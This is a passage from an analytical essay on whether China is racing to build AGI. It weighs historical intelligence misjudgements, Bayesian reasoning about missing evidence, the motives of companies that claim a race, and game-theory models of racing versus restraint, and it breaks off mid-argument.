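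Spending shows the same pattern. In early 2025, Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year. ChinaTalk compares this with 2024 capital spending of $77.8 billion by Amazon, $75.6 billion by Microsoft and $52.6 billion by Google. Alibaba's plan was the largest a private Chinese company had ever announced for AI infrastructure, but its annual amount was only about a third of Google's spending.

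A country that is far behind in chips can still be close behind in models, because it knows which methods work, can read published research, and can train its models on the answers of better ones. So a gap of a few months does not prove that China has a crash programme. DeepSeek came close to the frontier with a hedge fund's money, and several competing companies with good engineers could keep up in the same way without central direction.

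A large gap would not prove the opposite. The Soviet Union had a crash programme to build an atomic bomb for years before it had a bomb, and in 1948 it was still a whole weapon behind. Suppose that China has a tenth of America's computing power, and that its government triples this in a desperate effort to reach AGI. If America stood still, China would have:

0.1 × 3 = 0.3

It would still have less than a third as much as the United States, and its models might still be many months behind. A state may also start a crash programme because it is losing. Information about who controls China's chips and what they are being used for is better evidence of whether it has such a programme than its latest model's scores.

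## How reliable are judgements about a rival's programme?

Intelligence analysts have often had to judge whether another country had a secret weapons programme and how advanced it was. They have seriously overestimated some programmes and underestimated others, and six well-known cases show what went wrong. These cases can't show how often such judgements are wrong, because historians pay more attention to failures than to estimates that turned out roughly right.

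### Three overestimates

Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. They had good reasons to fear this. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and according to HistoryNet, when the Allies attacked a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is used in one kind of reactor, Germany quickly rebuilt it. But according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never expanded it into a large industrial programme.

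General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered the Alsos mission to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. In November 1944 the mission reached Strasbourg, where German physicists refused to talk but had left plenty of papers. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific head, concluded from these that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. The Americans had spent almost two years racing a rival that had already given up trying to build a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he heard this, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

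The "missile gap" scare began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik. American analysts were already studying Soviet guided missiles. The CIA's *Office of Scientific Intelligence The Original Wizards of Langley*, a collection of declassified documents, includes estimates from 1954 and 1955. In 1958 analysts thought that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961 the analysts had photographs from the first spy satellites and had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians usually put the true number at about four. The United States was well ahead, but it still later deployed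 1,000 new Minuteman missiles.

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded five months later. Their inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Much of the case about biological weapons had depended on an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted making up his story. Saddam Hussein had added to the confusion, partly because he wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons.

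### Three underestimates

At the end of the Second World War, Groves predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build an atomic bomb, and President Truman thought it never would, according to War on the Rocks. But the intelligence agencies' report in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was even remotely possible and mid-1953 as the most probable.

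The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, ten months before the earlier date and almost four years before the later one. According to a historical article from the CIA, the agency had circulated its estimate of 1953 again five days before the test. The National Security Archive reports that one CIA office repeated that estimate in September, three days before Truman announced the Soviet test, because its analysts had little contact with the people who studied scientific intelligence.

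The analysts had admitted that they could not determine the exact status of the Soviet project, and in another report they called a ten-year estimate "at best educated guesswork". They had also heard that lack of progress had seriously disturbed the Soviet leadership in the summer of 1947. But they did not know that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Moscow details of the American design. They also knew too little about the reactor that made the plutonium. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* places this reactor in a secret city near Chelyabinsk, in the Urals. The shock of the test contributed to NSC 68, an American policy paper of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. The National Security Archive says the Soviet Union had kept its project secret precisely to avoid such a response.

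The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for much longer. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons and then greatly expanded its work on them, much of it inside Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was, with tens of thousands of employees, only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and let foreigners visit some civilian sites, but never its military laboratories.

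International inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s and found nothing seriously wrong. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that thousands of people had been working on a bomb. One of their methods was to enrich uranium with huge magnets. The United States had done this in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned it as inefficient, so Western analysts had hardly considered that Iraq might choose it. The International Atomic Energy Agency later negotiated broader inspection rights with states that would accept them.

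### Why do the same mistakes recur?

In all six cases, analysts or their political leaders had too little evidence and filled the gaps with assumptions. Sometimes they assumed a rival would think as they did. The Manhattan Project's scientists believed a bomb was possible and worth an enormous effort, so they expected German physicists to believe it too. Forty years later, analysts who considered magnetic separation obsolete didn't expect Iraqi engineers to use it. Someone who thinks AGI will come only from huge language models could make the same mistake about Chinese institutes trying other methods.

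Analysts also tend to correct for their last mistake. The Soviet bomb and Sputnik had both arrived sooner than they expected, which made a rapid build-up of missiles seem plausible. The presidential commission that investigated the 2002 estimate on Iraq found that the memory of 1991 had influenced the estimate. The agencies had missed a real programme once and were determined not to do so again, and they treated the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well.

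A government that has been underestimating Chinese AI might therefore overestimate it after the next surprise. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 was such a surprise, though it was weak evidence of the Chinese government's plans because DeepSeek is a private company.

### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Anyone can download and test many of China's best AI models. Chinese companies also publish research, advertise for staff and look for customers. Rendall and colleagues write that AI does not yet have the level of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race. An outsider can therefore know much more about Chinese AI than Goudsmit knew about German physics before he reached Strasbourg.

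In other ways, AI is harder to judge than a weapons programme. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or to train a secret model. AI's purpose is also less obvious than a missile's, because people may use the same model to write advertisements and to look for flaws in enemy software.

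A nuclear test shows that a country has a bomb. American aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive dust from the air, and only a few people doubted the result. But AGI might not arrive in a single event, and experts already disagree about whether it has arrived.

The historical cases are most useful for judging a small state project inside or beside a large commercial industry. Biopreparat hid military work behind real civilian work, and a Chinese ministry could do the same in an AI company. The cases are less useful for judging a crash programme that takes over much of the country's computing power, because such a programme would be harder to hide. Companies that lost their chips would struggle to serve their customers, and many employees would know why.

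### How do analysts guard against these errors?

One safeguard is to separate a rival's capabilities from its intentions. The 1958 figure of 500 missiles was an estimate of what Soviet industry could produce, but many readers treated it as a forecast. Similarly, an estimate of how many AI chips China could gather in one place doesn't show whether its leaders have ordered anyone to gather them. Military planners often prefer to judge by capabilities, because a government can change its intentions quickly. But planners who consider only capabilities will see a threat in every rich country with good engineers.

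Another safeguard is to test several explanations at once. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described a method for this in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts first list all the reasonable hypotheses and important evidence. They then take each item of evidence in turn and judge how well it fits each hypothesis. An item that fits them all equally well doesn't help analysts choose between them, just as a fever shows that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. Analysts look mainly for evidence against each hypothesis, and tentatively prefer the one with the least against it. Finally, they identify the few items their conclusion depends on and check whether any could be mistaken or planted.

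Suppose China is either running a crash programme to build AGI or mainly trying to spread AI throughout its economy. The Bank of China's trillion-yuan support for AI and robotics fits both hypotheses, so it does little to distinguish them. Chips that sit partly idle in scattered data centres are much harder to reconcile with a crash programme. An analyst who only collected evidence for a crash programme would count the bank's money as evidence and might never look at the idle chips.

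Heuer's method makes analysts' reasoning easier to criticise, but it may not make their conclusions more accurate. When David Mandel and colleagues tested it in 2018, analysts who had learned and used the method judged the usefulness of information better than those who had not, but their probability judgements were slightly less accurate. Averaging several analysts' probability judgements did improve accuracy.

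The analysts also have to word their conclusion so that readers understand it. In 1951 Sherman Kent, who helped run the CIA's office for national estimates, approved a report that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what this meant, and Kent said odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had thought they were much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the phrase, what odds they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

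American agencies now have a standard scale of probability terms in Intelligence Community Directive 203, a set of rules for written analysis. For example, "unlikely" means a probability of 20 to 45%, and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%. Under the directive, analysts should also keep probability separate from confidence, which depends on how good their sources and reasoning are. One analyst may put the chance of a hidden programme at 10% after reading newspapers, while another gives the same figure after years of reports from a well-placed official. The first should have much less confidence in the estimate and expect new evidence to change it more.

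Such rules would have helped readers of the estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, because the predicted date was easier to remember than the doubts about it. They would not have exposed Klaus Fuchs, who was passing bomb secrets to the Soviets.

### What does it mean to find nothing?

People who find no sign of a Chinese crash programme may conclude either that there isn't one or that China is hiding it. How much finding no sign should change their minds depends on how likely they would be to find one if the programme existed.

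Take an analyst who begins with a 20% chance that China has a hidden crash programme. She thinks that open sources would reveal nothing in 40% of cases where such a programme exists. Where it does not exist, they would reveal nothing in 95% of cases, and the other 5% are false alarms from rumours, boasts or bad translations. She can imagine 100 equally likely situations, 20 with a programme and 80 without. She would find nothing in 8 of the 20 and in 76 of the 80, so the chance that there is a programme, given that she has found nothing, is:

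8 ÷ (8 + 76) ≈ 0.095

Her silent sources have cut the probability by about half, to roughly 10%. But suppose that China could conceal the programme 90% of the time. Then she would find nothing in 18 of the 20 situations with a programme, and the calculation becomes:

18 ÷ (18 + 76) ≈ 0.19

The probability has barely moved from 20%. The two cases differ in their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the evidence is finding nothing, and the ratio is about 0.42 in the first case (0.40 ÷ 0.95) and about 0.95 in the second. A ratio of exactly 1 would leave the probability unchanged.

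In this example, finding nothing can barely raise the probability of a programme, however good China is at hiding one. Even perfect concealment would raise it only to about 21%, and only because false alarms sometimes occur when there is no programme, so finding nothing slightly favours there being one. The agencies that treated missing evidence of Iraqi weapons as a sign of clever concealment were therefore making a mistake, because concealment could explain the lack of evidence without being evidence that the weapons existed.

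Further searches help only if they could find something that earlier ones could not. With the first set of figures, a second, fully independent search that also found nothing would lower the probability to about 4%, but it would stay near 10% if the analyst only reread the same newspapers.

The hard part is choosing between 40% and 90%, and there is no standard historical figure to use. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and its secrecy was meant mainly to keep Germany from finding out. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) says he could find hardly anything published about whether this worked. He adds that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence that it was unaware of the project, since German officials might have received reports and not believed them. The Soviet Union had spies inside the project,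 so it was much better hidden from Germany than from the Soviet Union.

Silence can also be a clue if it is new. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that physicists there were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it. Researchers who normally publish a lot are more likely to stop suddenly if they have started secret work, so a sudden gap has a likelihood ratio above 1. The absence of a Chinese announcement about a crash programme is not evidence either way, because China would announce nothing whether or not it had one.

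### Who says that China is racing?

Open sources also include the claims of companies and officials, many of whom would gain if others believed that China was racing to AGI. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces this claim through advertisements, congressional testimony, company submissions and press reports, and compares what each speaker wanted from the government with what they or their company stood to gain. One of the four presents much of this research in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

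Companies were using China as an argument against regulation as early as 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the government's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data. Defence companies also cited China when asking for more military spending on AI. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which had a $249 million deal with the Department of Defense, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

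The most relevant example is from 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". No public evidence has since confirmed that the Chinese project existed.

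Other studies found the same pattern. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and describes an "AI nationalism", in which American companies' work serves the country's values and interests. The AI Now Institute says companies and national security officials have used the race to oppose competition and privacy rules and to seek more state support. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". It also describes a failed attempt in Congress to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters of the ban argued that America would otherwise lose the race to China.

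This evidence shows who made the claim and what they asked for. It is weaker evidence that the claim changed any decision, since politicians may have wanted less regulation anyway, and it can't show what the speakers privately believed. Transformer grants that some of them are probably sincere. The companies also disagree about which policies the race justifies. Anthropic cites it to argue for tighter chip export controls, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

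Some officials also seem to have believed the claim. Amadori and colleagues quote a January 2025 Axios report that President Biden's senior staff were "unusually blunt in private" about their determination to stay ahead of China in AI. People are usually more candid in private, but officials who brief journalists on background still expect their message to be published.

The critics have funders and employers of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded two of the research groups that the article says shaped Biden's policy. Abiri teaches law at Peking University. Readers should know about these ties, but the ties don't make the critics' arguments wrong.

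### Does a motive make a claim false?

A company that would profit from a race may still be right that there is one. What matters is whether it would say the same thing if there were no race. Suppose that a company seeking a defence contract would claim that China has a crash programme 90% of the time if this were true and 80% of the time if it were false. An analyst who began with a 20% chance should raise it only slightly after hearing the claim:

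(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.22

If a company has a motive to say that China is racing to build AGI, its claim is almost worthless as evidence. But people who cite that motive to argue that China isn't racing also make a mistake. Both they and the company need evidence about China.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has such evidence when he calls the race to superintelligence a "dangerous fiction", because he has also studied Chinese policies and what Chinese advisers say. Rendall and colleagues quote his stronger statement that people associated with the United States have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story. This may be true of a race to superintelligence, but the idea of a rivalry over technology does not come only from Americans. Williams (2025), then at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, quotes Xi Jinping calling this contest the "front line and main battlefield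 of international competition".

Beijing has good reasons to understate its aims. If it announced a crash programme, Washington might tighten its controls on chips or start a crash programme of its own, much as it increased military spending after the Soviet test. A Chinese denial is therefore weak evidence, because Beijing would probably issue one whether or not it had such a programme. Beijing may also have reasons to exaggerate, as Khrushchev did, and Chinese scientists and local officials may exaggerate when they want money from the central government. Analysts therefore can't allow for secrecy by assuming that China's programme is always more ambitious than Chinese statements suggest.

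Rendall and colleagues compare technology companies to groups in earlier conflicts that had privileged information and an interest in exaggerating foreign threats. Government bodies can be in the same position. During the missile gap debate, the American air force wanted more bombers and missiles, and its intelligence staff gave higher estimates of Soviet missiles than the army and navy did. The staff may have believed all their estimates, since sincere people can still give too much weight to evidence that suits their employer.

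A national AGI project would create the same problem. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes that such a project have its own division to track adversaries' progress and prepare for events such as a rival developing AGI. Unlike the CIA analysts of 1949, the division's staff would be close to people who understand the technology. But the division would belong to an organisation that might lose its funding and purpose if the rival turned out not to be racing. Hastings-Woodhouse wants engineers to have a protected channel for dissent about safety, and analysts who doubted the rival's programme would need one just as much.

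## Does not knowing what a rival is doing favour racing?

An advocate of racing can admit that nobody outside Beijing knows whether China has a crash programme and still argue that the United States should race, on the grounds that racing is the better choice whether or not China is racing. This is the best argument for racing without knowing what China is doing, but whether it works depends on how good or bad each outcome would be, and on whether American racing would change what China does.

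### Racing whatever the rival does

The argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game that two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation devised in 1950 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both talk, even though both would do better if neither did. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the AI version, in which we would like to stop, but somebody worse will build AGI if we don't.

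Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign payoffs to the four possible outcomes, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and revise them as they argue against racing. The table shows "our" payoffs in three of their versions. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

| Game | Both hold back | Only we race | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
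| No-gain game | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival holds back, we get 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, we get 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so learning the rival's plans would not change our decision.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because haste makes a catastrophe more likely. This doesn't change the decision, since a state whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. The result is the no-gain game, which they don't name, in which a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

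They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in this game. That is true if a dominant strategy has to be better in every case. But racing is never worse here, and it is better if the rival races. Suppose that the rival will race with probability *r*, whatever we do. Our expected payoffs are:

Racing: 3(1 − *r*) + 1*r* = 3 − 2*r*

Holding back: 3(1 − *r*) + 0*r* = 3 − 3*r*

Racing is better by *r*, so even a 1% chance that the rival will race is a reason to race. An advocate could accept both revisions and still recommend racing.

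The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. In this game, the payoff when both states hold back rises to 5, because they can then cooperate to reduce the dangers of AI. Holding back now has an expected payoff of 5(1 − *r*), which is better than 3 − 2*r* if *r* is less than two-thirds. The better choice therefore now depends on how likely we think the rival is to race. But the two extra points depend on the states cooperating if neither races, and advocates of racing doubt that they would.

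Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached a similar result without assuming cooperation. A state that races alone also takes the risks of haste, but their payoff for racing alone doesn't reflect those risks. If racing alone were worth only 2, and the other payoffs in the no-gain game stayed the same, holding back would be better whenever the rival was less than 50% likely to race. They also leave aside the possibility that losing control of AI would be worse than losing to China. If a race between two states were likely to end in human extinction, holding back could be better even against a rival that was certain to race.

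### What if our racing makes the rival race?

These calculations treat the rival's decision as something we cannot affect. In the no-gain game, the case for restraint also requires that the rival be more likely to race if we do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is. By racing, a state may convince its rival that racing is the only way to stay safe, or that the two could never agree to hold back.

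Let *p* be the probability that the rival races if we hold back, and *q* the probability that it races if we race. The expected payoffs in the no-gain game become:

Holding back: 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 3*p*

Racing: 3(1 − *q*) + *q* = 3 − 2*q*

Holding back is better if *p*, the chance that the rival races when we don't, is less than 2*q*/3, where *q* is the chance that it races when we do. For example, if *q* is 90%, holding back is better as long as *p* is less than 60%.

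The same premise can justify restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma, though the rival must be much more responsive. With *q* at 0.9, *p* has to be below about 0.27. Restraint can be better there, even though racing is better whatever the rival does, because the choice affects what the rival does. A student would make a similar mistake if she decided not to study for an exam because studying is a waste of time both if she is going to pass and if she is going to fail. She would be forgetting that studying affects whether she passes.

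Two American analysts may know equally little about China's present plans and still reach opposite conclusions about whether to race. Suppose one thinks there is a 30% chance that China will race whatever America does, a 60% chance that it will race only if America does, and a 10% chance that it won't race at all. Then *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.9. In the no-gain game, holding back is worth 2.1 and racing 1.2. If the other analyst's figures are 70%, 20% and 10%, *q* is still 0.9, but *p* is 0.7. Holding back is then worth only 0.9 and racing still 1.2, so she should prefer to race. They disagree about how China would respond, which even a perfect report on its current projects might not reveal.

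Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the payoffs are just as uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, but the threshold depends on the payoffs' sizes. If the payoff when both race were 2 instead of 1, the threshold at *q* = 0.9 would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. A government can use the calculation to see which beliefs its decision depends on, but not to work out what it should decide.

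An advocate of racing may also think that *q* is lower than *p*. If America raced so fast that China saw no hope of catching up, China might give up or accept a deal, as Aschenbrenner hopes. Racing would then discourage China as well as protect America. This is possible, but a rival that is only months behind has little reason to give up, and one that expects to lose may try something more dangerous than racing.

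Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, concede that a government could have reason to race. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence if the United States doesn't, with a result it considers just as bad. A government that cares above all about its own survival will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. If it put the chance of China developing superintelligence at 5%, it would stop. The example assumes that American success would remove the danger from China, and leaves out what China might do while the United States was still building.

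### What would the rival have to see?

A country's restraint can influence a rival only if the rival sees it early enough to change its own plans. China would behave the same way whether the United States was secretly holding back or secretly racing.

Katzke and Futerman expect a large project to be visible in its energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers' activities. A state can therefore show a rival fairly easily that it is racing, but it would find it much harder to show that it isn't. The American government could decline to start a crash programme while American companies kept building enormous data centres, and Beijing might not care whether the government or the companies were behind the work. A company that delays a model for safety reasons may look to a foreign analyst as if it is hiding one. For restraint to work, Beijing would need to see America do something it would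 be unlikely to do if it were racing, such as limit its largest data centres.

The race against Germany in the Second World War is a poor model for a race against China, partly because the Manhattan Project was secret, whereas China can read about American plans in the newspapers. Because of that secrecy, the project could hardly have provoked Germany into building a bomb, and in this respect the Americans lost little by racing. The Soviet Union, however, learned of the project from its spies and did respond. After the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a much larger effort to catch up.

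### The security dilemma

States often face a security dilemma, in which the steps one takes to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A fortress protects its owner without threatening anyone far away, whereas a tank can be used to defend or attack.

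AI is more like the tank, because a data centre that trains a model to find flaws in software can help its owner either repair those flaws or attack through them. Fearon argues that defenders may find countermeasures, so it is less clear whether AI makes attack easier. But Rendall and colleagues point out that, because AI is hard to measure, both sides in a confrontation might expect to win.

In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described two models of how such conflicts develop. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression, and threats make the conflict worse. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand, and it takes any concession as a sign of weakness. People usually cite 1914 as an example of the spiral model and the failure to deter Hitler as an example of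 the deterrence model.

| | China mainly fears America | China wants to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| America races | China races in response, and both are less safe | America may keep its lead, at the risk of an accident |
| America holds back | China can hold back too | China may win |

Not knowing what China wants therefore leads people to opposite policies. Someone who already suspects that the deterrence model is right will conclude that America must race, while someone who suspects a spiral will conclude that it mustn't provoke China. New evidence may not settle the disagreement, because both models predict that China would build a large computing cluster, and a Chinese proposal for joint limits might be a sincere offer or an attempt to slow America down.

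A believer in deterrence can reply that racing unnecessarily is the smaller mistake, because it wastes money and increases tension, whereas if America fails to stop an aggressor, it may lose its freedom forever. That was a good argument for buying more tanks than necessary. It is much weaker if racing also raises the chance of losing control of AI, because an unnecessary race might then have permanent effects too.

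### What can Beijing infer about America?

Chinese analysts likewise have to judge from speeches, budgets and buildings whether the United States is racing to AGI. They have plenty of evidence that it is, such as the congressional commission's call for a new Manhattan Project and the White House's aim of global dominance in AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Katzke and Futerman note that in a 2024 essay Dario Amodei wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and spoke of an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

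An American can explain much of this away. The commission only gives advice, the White House's plan doesn't mention AGI, and Amodei has since called for a slower pace. The American government has also repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently tried to race. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw other signs that there was no race yet: governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers gave away many frontier models.

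Beijing may not be convinced by these explanations. Its analysts might think the commission revealed what the government really wanted, or that the chip sales were a concession to Nvidia that Washington would soon reverse. American analysts who infer an AGI programme from a few characters in a Chinese plan should expect their Chinese counterparts to take an explicit call for a Manhattan Project at least as seriously. If Beijing concludes that America will race whatever China does, then *p* and *q* are equal from its point of view, and the no-gain game gives it a reason to race too.

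The stag hunt shows how a race could begin merely because both sides expected one. In that game, each side should hold back if it thinks the other is less than two-thirds likely to race. Suppose both put the probability at 60%, so both hold back. After an American president gives a belligerent speech, China raises its estimate to 70% and starts to race. American analysts see the new Chinese projects and raise their estimate above two-thirds, so America races too. The analysts who had warned of a Chinese race turn out to be right, although the payoffs never changed and neither side wanted a race. If both sides had begun at 70%, a reassuring speech could have had the opposite effect.

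Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could push China into one in this way. There is no public evidence yet that such talk led to any particular Chinese decision. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to want AGI, and Beijing has its own reasons to want advanced AI. The danger is greatest if China's leaders are undecided, because American speeches will make little difference if they have already made up their minds.

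### When is an AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Abraham and colleagues derive their payoffs from assumptions about the race instead of choosing values that seem reasonable. In their model, two identical countries choose once, at the same time, between a normal and an accelerated pace of development. Exactly one of them builds AGI first and gets a benefit *A*, while the other gets a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which represents the extra risk of catastrophe.

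A country that accelerates against a slower rival increases its expected benefit by:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

If this gain is larger than *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries will accelerate even though both would prefer a slower race. If it is smaller than *c*, the race is like the stag hunt, and each prefers to do whatever the other does.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3. The gain is then 0.2 × 60, or 12. If the cost is 10, both countries accelerate, and each ends up 10 points worse off than if neither had. If the cost is 15, neither wants to accelerate first.

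In this second case, a country still needs to be confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Compared with accelerating, choosing the normal pace leaves it 3 points better off if its rival does the same, but 12 points worse off if its rival accelerates. It should hold back only if it thinks the rival is less than 20% likely to accelerate. If the cost of catastrophe were 60, it could hold back as long as that probability was below 80%. The danger of AGI therefore has to be much greater than the gain from racing, not just somewhat greater, before a country can safely hold back despite a substantial chance that its rival is racing.

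The model probably makes racing look too attractive against a rival that is already racing. It assumes that both countries face the full danger as soon as one accelerates, so the second adds none by joining in. Two hurried projects might well be more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge would change the game. They also assume that both countries know all the payoffs and judge the risks in the same way, and they leave incomplete information to later work. Their model is therefore more useful for understanding when racing is tempting than for understanding how ignorance about a rival affects that temptation.

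They also consider a version in which countries choose repeatedly and AGI may arrive in any round. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. This threat works best if AGI probably won't arrive in the next round and slower development brings large benefits in the meantime. It works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration. A government that believes AGI is about to arrive has less reason to rely on the threat, because there may be no later round in which to carry it out.

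Restraint looks more achievable in other models. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of AGI. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Dung and Aguirre co-wrote the second paper, so it isn't an entirely independent check on their earlier arguments.

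### Can knowing more make a race more dangerous?

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) that better information about rivals could make everyone less safe. In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a certain level of skill and chooses how much effort to put into safety, which slows it down. The team with the highest skill minus safety effort wins. The less effort the winner put into safety, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster that harms every team.

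In one example, two such teams regard each other's victory as no better than disaster. Complete safety sets a team back one point, and the more skilled team starts 0.3 points ahead. If both know this, the leader can give up only 0.3 points for safety, because if it gave up more, the follower could overtake it by abandoning safety altogether. The chance of disaster is then 70%. If each team instead thought a safe victory by the other was half as good as its own, the follower would be less willing to take such a risk. The leader could then give up 0.6 points for safety, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%.

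Armstrong and his colleagues compared teams that knew nobody's skill, not even their own, with teams that knew only their own and teams that knew everyone's. The danger generally increased as the teams knew more. Teams that know they are almost level have a strong reason to keep cutting corners on safety, while teams that don't know how close the race is have to choose a level of safety that suits both narrow and wide gaps.

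Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reached a more qualified conclusion in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). In their model, teams that learn they are far apart may stop cutting corners, since doing so would not change the result, but teams that learn they are close may cut more. The second effect tends to outweigh the first when a small lead in performance greatly increases a team's chance of winning. In that case, publishing exactly how many months separate America from China could make both less careful.

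But both models assume that every team is already racing and is uncertain only about how capable the others are. If America learned that China wasn't trying to build AGI, it could slow down without fear of losing. So learning whether a rival is racing can make everyone safer, even if learning how close it is to AGI makes the race worse.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify racing also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. They assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They then ask how China would react to an American project to build superintelligence.

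If China believed that the project would destroy its nuclear deterrent, it would have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded. It could use cyberattacks or bomb data centres and chip factories, and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for America to avoid this danger, none of which helps the argument for racing much:

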